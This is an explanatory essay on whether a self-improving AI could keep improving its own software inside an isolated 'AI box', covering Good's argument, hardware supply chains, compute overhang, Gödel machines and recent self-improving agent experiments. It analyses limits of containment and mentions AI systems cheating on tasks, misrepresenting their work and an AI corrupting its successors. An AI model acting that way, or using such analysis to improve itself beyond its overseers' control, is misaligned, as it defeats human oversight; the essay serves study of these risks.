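# Why self-improving AI would not need human help from outside, and what an AI box could and could not prevent

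## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether one could happen, and part of that argument is about how much human help it would need. If progress depended on faster computer chips, someone would have to manufacture them, which takes workers, factories and usually years. But an AI system that could improve its own software would need only the machines it already runs on, so it could keep improving inside an AI box, an isolated computer system with few, restricted channels in and out.

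The claim has two parts. The first is that improving software requires no human action outside the machine. The second is that this work could therefore continue inside an AI box. Someone could accept the first part and doubt the second. An AI system might write better training programs without help but still stall after a few rounds in a box because it had run out of useful data or computing power.

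### The terms

Hardware is the physical equipment of a computer, such as chips, memory, cables and cooling. Software is the programs and data that hardware stores and the programs it runs. Compute means computing power, whether developers use it to train AI systems, run them or do experiments.

A trained model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, consists of code and weights. Engineers, and now often AI systems, write the code, which defines the model's structure and training procedure. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a big model, that the training procedure adjusts little by little until the model does well on its examples and exercises. Most of what a model can do depends on its weights, so the older picture of an AI "rewriting its own source code" only loosely fits current systems. A model that edited only its code could make itself faster or cheaper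 to run. To become much more capable, it would usually have to train new weights for itself or a successor, which requires compute and data.

The subject needs a broad sense of "software". In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count improvements to data, algorithms, code and the working processes of AI research and development (R&D) as software advances. They use "hardware advances" to mean improvements in the quality or quantity of computing equipment.

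Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes itself or its successor better, including better at making further improvements. A compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions for a chip, can improve itself without meeting that last condition. Engineers can run an optimizing compiler on its own source code and get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler translates code exactly as the old one did, so it is no better at improving programs, and running it on itself again gains nothing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the stricter notion to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s reserved the term for self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve.

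Writers differ on how much of the work an AI must do for a process to count as "recursive self-improvement." The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work, and also when the AI builds an entirely new system instead of altering its own files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that the improvement loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, with no single program rewriting itself. It reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for cases where AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and installing successive improvements, with limited human direction.

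The claim about the box assumes at least the autonomous kind of self-improvement. AI companies today have the mixed kind, though the mixture is changing quickly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

An intelligence explosion is rapid recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues mean that advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. A software intelligence explosion is driven by better algorithms, training methods, data and code while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could plausibly bring faster and faster advances once AI systems can fully automate AI R&D. This work is relevant to AI boxes because an AI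 in a box to which nobody delivers new machines would be in roughly the same situation.

Containment is any measure that restricts what an AI can do to the rest of the world, and an AI box is one such measure. A simple box might be a computer with no network connection, where operators type questions and read answers. A sealed laptop and a sealed data centre are both AI boxes, but the data centre might hold a large computing overhang (existing hardware that better software could suddenly put to much fuller use). Whether an AI could improve itself far inside a box therefore depends heavily on which kind of box is meant.

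### Where the argument comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

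Ord observes that the argument relies on a repetition Good left implicit, in which the first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Good came close to stating this in the paper's opening summary, with the line "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", and declined to guess what principles those machines would use.

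However, Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably." Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or take a long time. If each gain were half the size of the last, the gains would total only twice the first one, and progress would level off. Good also set the starting point higher than the argument needs. A system that matched expert AI researchers at AI research could start the same loop, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

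Designing a better machine is also different from making one. If the improvement is in the hardware, somebody has to build it. With a program, the finished code is the product. A new trained model falls in between, since the system must still carry out the training but can do so on existing machines. The software version of Good's argument is meant to show how an intelligence explosion could happen without building new hardware.

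Yudkowsky calls a system that would begin this way a seed AI, meaning an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and so to begin recursive self-improvement. It could start well below human ability, whereas Good's machine starts far above it. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a site that hosted much of this debate, describes a program of perhaps minimal intelligence that reaches the human level or beyond over many iterations, rewriting its source code "without human intervention". Because this definition includes independence from people, calling a system a seed AI assumes the first half of the claim. It leaves open whether anyone could build such a system.

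Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* (2018), an article on the idea of runaway technological growth, states that machines designing faster hardware would still need humans to create that hardware or to program factories, whereas an AI could rewrite its own source code inside an AI box. Editors had marked the statement about hardware "citation needed", and the statement about the box had no source either. A later copy of the article drops the tag but still gives no source, so the claim has to be judged on its premises.

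### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. An AI system can do AI research well enough to produce a better version of itself or a better successor. (Engineering.)
2. The improvement can lie entirely in software, so that the better system runs on the same machines. (Engineering.)
3. Producing, testing and installing that software takes no human action outside the machines. (Engineering.)
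4. Each improvement leaves the system able to find and afford further ones, despite harder problems and a fixed supply of compute. (Economics.)
5. An AI box restricts what passes between the system and the world, and leaves the system free to change its own software inside. (Containment.)

Conclusion: an AI system could go on improving itself inside an AI box.

The first premise is already partly true. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or fail outright, so people have to step in. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long R&D projects by mid-2028. Completing whole rounds of improvement without anyone stepping in would be a further achievement.

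The premise that nobody outside has to act is worth testing if "act" means contributing ideas, code, training examples or decisions about what to try next. People may still keep the power on. If supplying electricity and repairs also counted, the premise would be false of every machine now running, because every data centre depends on people for both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that autonomous improvement need not mean independence from human infrastructure, as long as one specifies how much human involvement remains and where.

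The economic premise is about how much better the system gets at research over many rounds, relative to how much harder the remaining problems get. Unlike the other premises, it could not be established by inspecting a single AI system. Someone could accept every engineering premise and still reject the conclusion by rejecting this one.

The fifth premise, about containment, depends mostly on how people define and build boxes. A box blocks channels to the outside, but this doesn't stop a program inside from training another program. Operators could add a takeoff limit, which restricts an AI's ability to improve itself, and the premise would then be false for that box.

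### Possible, fast, dangerous

The conclusion would be true even of a boxed system that became 1% better every year. The five premises don't imply that the improvement would be fast or dangerous, though people often take the conclusion to include both claims.

Speed depends on the size of each gain and on what Ord calls the generation time, the time a round of improvement takes, from one system to its better successor. Suppose each round makes a system 10% better by some agreed measure. The system would become twice as good in a little over seven years if each round took a year, and in under two months if each round took a week. It would be equally independent of outside help in both cases. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even demonstrating that systems had become better at making improvements over a few generations would not show that the gains could compound and accelerate.

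Chan and colleagues list several frictions that could slow progress. Returns to research diminish as the easy ideas run out, experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time (a large training run can last three months or more). An AI in a box would face all of these, and the limits on compute and data might well be tighter there because no new supplies arrive. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could overcome the frictions, but they call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

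Researchers have been divided too. In a 2017 survey of machine learning researchers that Wikipedia summarizes, 29% called an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely, 21% thought the chance was about even, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates the systems that now write most of the code at AI companies, so I would not rely on it much as a guide to opinion today.

Danger depends on what the system would do with its abilities and on what people would do with the system. Good recognized the first point, and called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Ord gives reasons for concern that apply with or without a box. For instance, a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance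 to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

Some of the danger remains even if the AI never gets out. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced systems could threaten existing institutions. A company or government that kept a rapidly improving system perfectly isolated, and carried its designs out by hand, would have that kind of access.

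## Why would faster hardware depend on people when better software would not?

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often ask whether AI systems could build better computer chips fast enough to drive one. Forethought replies that they might not need to, because software can be improved without waiting for a factory. This reply depends on the fact that turning an idea into a working chip takes very different steps from turning one into a working program.

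### From a chip design to a running machine

Suppose an AI system finds a way to double the speed of AI chips. The improvement might be a better circuit design that today's factories can make, or a new way of making chips. New manufacturing methods can be very slow to arrive. Ord puts the time to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on current chips, at decades. A new design for an existing factory is the quicker case, and even that has to go through several hands. (The typical times for each step are rough, and companies in a hurry beat some of them.)

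Engineers first turn the idea into a complete plan for a chip with billions of transistors. This usually takes a year or more, much of it spent simulating the circuit and looking for errors, because an error in the finished chip causes months of delay. AI systems already help with this step, and it is the easiest one to hand over to them entirely because its output is a computer file.

Then a factory has to make the chip. Its machines build circuits on silicon wafers in many hundreds of steps, and a batch takes around three months. Robots carry the wafers, but technicians maintain the equipment, and other companies supply the gases, chemicals and spare parts. If the existing factories are full, somebody has to build another, which takes several years and can cost more than ten billion dollars.

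The wafers then go to a packaging plant, often in another country, where staff and machines spend several weeks cutting them into chips, attaching memory and testing the results. The chips also need a data centre to run in. Construction crews take a year or two to build a new one, and even if an old one has room, technicians still have to install the machines, network and cooling. An electricity company has to supply the power, and where the grid has no spare capacity, a new connection can take longer than constructing the data centre.

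Companies do some of these steps at the same time, so the total time is less than the sum of the individual steps. Even so, according to Chan and colleagues, hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. An AI system that finished the design in an afternoon would save perhaps a year, but every later step would take as long as before.

### From a new program to a running model

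A software improvement also starts with an idea. An AI system can write the code and test it in a small experiment, which might take minutes or days. If the system changes the scaffold (the ordinary program that gives a model tools and instructions), the new version can start work within seconds. If it changes how the model learns, the developer's machines have to train new weights, which can take months for a large model. Either way, the machines that ran the old version can then load the new one, and the improved system can resume AI research almost at once.

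The software loop is not always quick. A three-month training run takes about as long as making a batch of wafers, but it needs no deliveries or building work, and nobody has to touch the machines unless something breaks. Ord argues that one very short loop, in which a system keeps redesigning its own scaffold around an unchanged model, would probably soon run out of gains, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

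Software improvements also spread further. Suppose a company replaces a tenth of its chips with ones that are twice as fast, which raises its total computing power by 10%. If it instead finds a program that does the same job with half the computing, every machine it owns can do twice as much of that job, and it doesn't have to buy new hardware.

### A hardware explosion, worked through

People have modelled an intelligence explosion driven by chips, and the models show where the physical steps matter. The simplest version, which Ord gives as a toy model, starts with computing speeds that double every two years. AI systems then take over the research. After the first doubling they run on chips that are twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of research in one. The doubling after that takes half a year, and the total time is

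2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The model predicts infinitely fast computers at the four-year mark, but long before that it requires new chips sooner than any factory could make them. The fourth doubling has to take three months, about as long as it takes to process one batch of wafers. The tenth has to take less than a day and a half, including the time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

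A small change to the assumptions removes the infinity. Suppose each doubling at first takes one year of research, which faster chips speed up, and one year of manufacturing and construction, which they don't. The doublings then take 2 years, 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on, but never less than one year. Computers still improve exponentially, and faster than before, but after four years they are only four times as fast as at the start.

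The model goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, whose own version was about money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He wrote *c* for the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 at the start. He wrote *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* for the rate of spending on AI researchers. His two equations are

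d*c*/d*t* = *R x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*,

where *A* is about 0.173, the value that gives a doubling of *x* every four years when *c* stays at 1. In words, spending turns into more researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper, so that the same spending buys more researchers still. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

For any positive *R*, *c* goes to infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated this time as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1, and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. *R* = 1 means spending enough in a year, at the starting prices, to match the entire human computer science community. Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. He thought the infinity showed that the equations would break down, but still expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

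In this model, the step people control is spending. A budget a hundred times smaller delays the explosion by about 17 years. If *R* is zero, *c* stays at 1 forever, because computing keeps getting cheaper but nobody buys any for the artificial researchers. The model leaves out the other thing people do, which is build the machines. In the model, money turns into working computers with no delay, so even the 4.62 years is too short for a world where computers have to be manufactured.

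Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, argued that faster chips would speed up chip design much more if the engineers ran on the chips than if they only used them as tools. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would only cut the time for a doubling from 18 months to about 17. A commenter objected that nobody could design a modern chip on ten-year-old computers, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would just buy more of them. But if the engineers were programs running on the chips, the next doubling would take 9 months. This result assumed that robots, factories, investors and customers all sped up as well, and Yudkowsky called the scenario thoroughly unrealistic. Hanson complained in the comments that it left out what even the simplest models of economic growth include.

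### Machines that already exist

A software improvement can only avoid the need for new hardware if there are already machines for it to run on. How much it gains depends on the size of the computing overhang. The Alignment Forum's entry *Computing Overhang*, which cites a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, notes that an overhang can arise when the old algorithms used the machines badly. The machines need not be idle. If a company needs a thousand chips to run one AI researcher, and then finds a program that needs only one chip, it can run a thousand researchers on the same chips.

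The idea came out of an older argument about when human-level AI would arrive. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes a version made by Solomonoff and others. In that version, computing power greater than a human brain's would be cheap within several decades. The software would probably follow within two decades of that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The argument is weakest in its step from cheap hardware to software, because programmers might take much longer than that to write it.

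But a delay would not make the eventual change gentler. Salamon (2011) pointed out that if software is what holds AI back, there may be enough hardware to run it at far more than human speed by the time somebody writes it. In a blog post signed Anders3 (2010), Sandberg called such a late arrival risky, and preferred an early one in which scarce hardware held AI back and people had more time to prepare. On this view, slow progress in software could be bad for safety if chip-making carried on as usual.

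How large is the overhang now? Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run on the machines it already has, if it had a system as good at AI research as a human expert. Models write in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average. OpenAI alone has the machines to generate something like 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. So

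10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

or 20 million. They allow the figure for a day's work to be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The range is wide, but it covers only one of the uncertainties. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times more, 20 million copies would become 200,000. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. Twenty million copies of one model would often produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and their experiments would need additional computing power. The number is therefore best read as a count of working hours, and is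 a poor guide to how fast research would go. Even so, the low end of the range would enormously increase the labour available, without any new chips.

Software could also make that workforce grow. A change that halves the compute a model needs, without making it worse, lets the same hardware run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI research is fully automated, today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base the pace on the falling price of a given level of performance, which has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task. Some of that drop came from better hardware, which a system in an AI box would not get.

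A box would also hold fewer machines. At a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity, the same arithmetic gives 20,000 researchers, or 2,000 at the low end, which is still about as many as a large AI company employs.

### Could one project outgrow its suppliers?

Having many researchers might not be enough if most progress comes from elsewhere. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It plans to use each of its tools to improve the others and keep the improvements to itself, until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

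The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help them build better tools. He saw where computing was going earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights before they are much use, and those insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

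Yudkowsky agreed with some of this. He wrote that a company that builds better software still has to buy chips from Intel and power from the electric company. If the software company keeps its inventions secret, its suppliers can't use them to make better chips or cheaper electricity, so its gains compound only through its own work. He thought a project would become more likely to pull away from everyone else as it took over more of its own supply chain. His example was a hypothetical molecular factory that could make its own parts and solar cells. A project could become self-sufficient gradually, since a factory might make 90% of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside.

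Hanson thought futurists imagine this kind of independence far too easily. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he had already argued that the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that they would be slow to give it up. In his view, small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay well ahead. He added in the debate that automation need not make production local, since automated plants could each specialise and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky replied that computers mostly do their own hard calculations, even though sending data to a distant specialised processor is very cheap. Hanson was not persuaded, and said both industries were probably well adapted to present conditions, which might change in either direction.

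Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much of an AI project's progress has to come from outside it. Yudkowsky thought AI would need less from outside than earlier tools did, partly because there was hardware that nobody yet knew how to use well, and partly because single insights would matter more. AI companies have since depended heavily on chips from a few suppliers, which supports Hanson on one point. But he was thinking of small teams, and a company that could run millions of AI researchers would have something like his large community of tool builders in-house. That community would be less varied than the real one and have fewer outside users to find faults, which might slow it down a good deal.

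Hanson's argument is also a stronger objection to the idea of one project taking over the world than to the idea of improvement inside a box. An isolated system could fall behind its rivals every year and still become far more capable than it was when its operators boxed it.

### Factories without people, laboratories with them

The contrast between hardware and software looks weaker if robots can run the factories. Chan and colleagues mention that AI could automate chip production by speeding up robotics. People would then have little to do in improving hardware except allow it. Wafers would still take time to process, although AI systems might shorten that too. For containment, it matters more that the factory would be outside the box. A boxed AI could use it only if designs went out and chips came in, and the operators could refuse both. They could put the factory inside the box, but it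 would need a steady supply of silicon, chemicals and spare parts. So even with complete automation, a boxed system could not make itself faster chips without physical goods entering the box.

Hardware's dependence on the outside world also gives governments something to control. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that advanced chip factories are so expensive and centralised that states could delay some kinds of AI by regulating them. Forethought observes that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, for example by tracking who owns how much of it, and warns that rapid software progress would soon make such measures out of date. The same number of chips would run much better systems.

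People might, however, stay in the software loop for a long time, because some of the work is still too hard for AI systems. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. A few tasks like that can hold up everything else. If people do a tenth of the work at their present speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the other nine tenths instantly. Yudkowsky made much the same point about factories in his debate with Hanson, arguing that automating one operation brings only a marginal gain while people still control many of the others.

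People may also stay involved by choice. A company could require a week of human review before any new model starts work on the next one, so each round of improvement would take at least a week. But the company could drop this rule under pressure from competitors without building or buying anything. The next model could take over the harder tasks from people almost as easily if it turned out to be good at debugging.

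## How can an AI system improve itself on the machines it already has?

Researchers have been designing self-improving programs for decades, at first only in theory. The strictest of these theoretical designs is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. More recent systems test each change instead, and several have become measurably better without new hardware.

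### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. The designer supplies the axioms, the statements that every proof starts from. They describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code, whatever the designer knows about its surroundings, and its goal. The goal is a utility, a number that the machine should make as large as possible. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

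*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time step, *T* is the last time step, and E means the expected value given the current state of the machine and its surroundings.

The proof searcher tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs, looking for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

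This rule takes later improvements into account. A machine that leaves its code alone goes on searching, so the utility of leaving the code alone includes any better rewrite it would find later. A rewrite that brought a quick gain but ruled out a much bigger one next year would fail the test. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense as long as the axioms are consistent, though they would also have to be true for the rewrite to work out well in practice. An optimal rewrite need not make the machine more intelligent. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

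Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because the first proof could take so long to find. The searcher Schmidhuber suggested runs many short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs exponentially less time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program could find a useful proof in a microsecond running alone, the machine would need around 10²⁰ microseconds, or 3 million years, to find it. In theory, this search still has the best possible order of speed, because the factor of 10²⁰ stays the same however hard the problem is. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that it should.

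For real AI systems, there may be no proof that a rewrite would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool sounds useful, but it might confuse the model if it suits a different way of working from the model's. Nobody knows how to derive the model's reaction from axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass over some good rewrites. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, since humans could not prove those statements either. In practice, engineers rarely wait for a proof and instead make the change and see whether the results improve.

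Schmidhuber thought a Gödel machine could improve its hardware as well as its software. One that will run for a hundred years might prove that it should spend the first ten building itself faster hardware. In an AI box, it could improve itself only by rewriting its software.

### Getting better at getting better

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes between programs that modify themselves, programs that improve themselves, and programs that also get better at improving themselves. Some computer viruses rewrite their code only to avoid detection, and work no better afterwards. Many ordinary programs tune themselves to a task, but their basic method stays fixed and the gains soon shrink. In recursive self-improvement, each version is better than the last at producing the next, and the system may replace its whole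 method several times. Engineering a faster kind of memory would meet this standard, but buying more memory would not.

In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of a self-improving AI system. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) still thought that no deployed system had convincingly achieved self-improvement.

Yampolskiy also collected reasons why recursive self-improvement might fail. Some are distant limits. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do, and some problems have no solution or already have a perfect one (programs can play checkers perfectly, so a smarter program could not do better). Other arguments, if correct, would mean that an AI could not improve itself much.

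One of these is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, so it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. However, this counts everything a program could ever turn into as something it can already do. By that standard, a newborn baby can already do calculus because it could learn to later. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a program rewriting itself to solve problems it can't solve now.

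A result by Matt Mahoney, which Yampolskiy cites, limits how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself, and it applies especially well to a sealed box. If each program in a chain writes the next with no input from outside, the first program and the number *n* together determine the *n*th program. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so after a million rounds the latest program can contain only about 20 bits more information than the first, apart from a fixed allowance. But "information" here means the length of the shortest possible description, which is a poor measure of ability. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet working out those moves takes an enormous amount of computing. A system in a box can become more capable by doing such computing, even though it gains almost no information in this sense.

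The biggest limit in practice has been the difficulty of telling whether a change is an improvement. If one version is better at chess and another is better at poker, somebody has to decide which counts for more. A system that outgrows its tests needs harder ones, and may have to judge abilities above its own. Yampolskiy also worried that small errors could pass unnoticed from version to version and build up until the system could no longer reliably judge its successors. He left open whether the whole process could run in an isolated system, or would need the internet, people or other AI systems.

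### What is there to rewrite?

Most of this theory is about programs made of readable code, but a modern model is mostly weights, which neither people nor the model can read in that way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang see this as an obstacle. They argue that a system needs an adequate description of its own workings to modify itself completely, and they find no evidence that current models have one.

Even so, a system without such a description would not necessarily need outside help. Engineers at AI companies don't understand their models' weights either, but they keep improving the models by running training programs that change those weights. Everything else that determines what a model can do is also in files on the machine: the code that defines its structure, the recipe for training it, and the data. An AI system could edit any of these, start a training run, and test the result.

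Self-improving systems differ in which of these things they change. The scaffold is the easiest to change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the weights to a worker's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A better scaffold can help the same weights do much more, and changing it takes minutes. For example, Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while fixing a software problem, as described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

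### Improving the scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaces the proof with an exam. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple coding agent. It consisted of a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then went like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
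2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added fairly ordinary features, such as the ability to view part of a file instead of the whole thing, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

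Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the agents got better at improving themselves or whether any agent would have found these features with enough attempts. They had the original agent make all the changes, and its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, because one bad change could spoil everything after it. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so always building on the top scorer could have missed the best agent.

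The improvements also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the run, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. The Polyglot result was somewhat inflated, however. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided its evolution, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

People supplied the model, the starting agent, the benchmark and the rules for running the archive. They also monitored the runs, but the agents chose and wrote the changes. The agents worked in sandboxes (restricted computing environments) with limited network access. The models ran outside the sandboxes, and the system reached them through their developers' online services. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in fees. Because the experiment relied on outside models, it did not take place in a sealed box. To repeat it in one, the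 operators would have to put a capable model and the machines to run it inside.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a handwritten step, which it could not change, to turn test logs into an instruction for the next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step part of the program that the agents can rewrite. Their system improved about as much as the original on Polyglot. It also worked on tasks outside coding, where the original mostly failed unless people adapted it by hand. For instance, its accuracy at predicting whether conferences accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71%, although part of this gain came from learning to give answers in the required format.

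Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the ability to make improvements transfers to a new task. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training and had them produce an agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that makes improvements, to see how good it had already become. Within 50 attempts, the evolved agents typically produced a grader with 63% accuracy, while the original agent typically produced one that scored zero. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, which had acquired features such as a record of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong.

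This is decent evidence that a system can learn to improve things in general, not just to do one task. But the advantage was mostly a head start. When both kinds of agent could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved ones reached 64% and the original reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The agents' code ran in containers (a type of sandbox) with time and memory limits and no general access to the outside network. However, the code relied on a commercial model, which stayed frozen.

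*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ELITE that never sees a test score while it is evolving. In each round, it reads its own code and writes seven proposals, each describing a weakness and a fix. It builds each proposal in a separate copy of its code, and simple scripts discard any copy that doesn't run properly. The model then reads the remaining copies, picks out ideas that fit together, and writes them into a single new agent.

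Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten rounds and tested it on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. They compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Both of those systems had used the same 60 tasks to guide their evolution. All three systems started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

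| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours to evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the better of its rivals. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had trained on, ELITE improved while its rivals barely did. This suggests that much of what the rivals learned was specific to SWE-bench Pro. A system in a box with only a few old tests might have the same problem, so ELITE's method looks promising for isolated improvement.

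The system still relied on people for its starting agent, its instructions on how to combine ideas, and the scripts. Without the scripts, the average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52%, below that of the starting agent, which is consistent with Yampolskiy's worry about accumulating errors. The scripts could run inside a box, but the experiment incurred fees for using the models online, so the complete system was probably not sealed off.

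Ord expects useful changes to the scaffold to run out fairly soon. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes the opposite hypothesis, that rewriting the scaffold could keep making new changes possible while the model stays frozen. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted change raised the score by about 22 percentage points, and the next four together added 5. That fits Ord's view better, but it is only one run, and the score had less room to rise after the first change.

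### Faster code for the same chips

An AI system can also speed up the programs that run on its chips. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025. People give it a program and a way to score that program automatically. Google's Gemini language models propose changes, the scorer runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps good versions to build on. AlphaEvolve works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that it usually improves programs other than itself.

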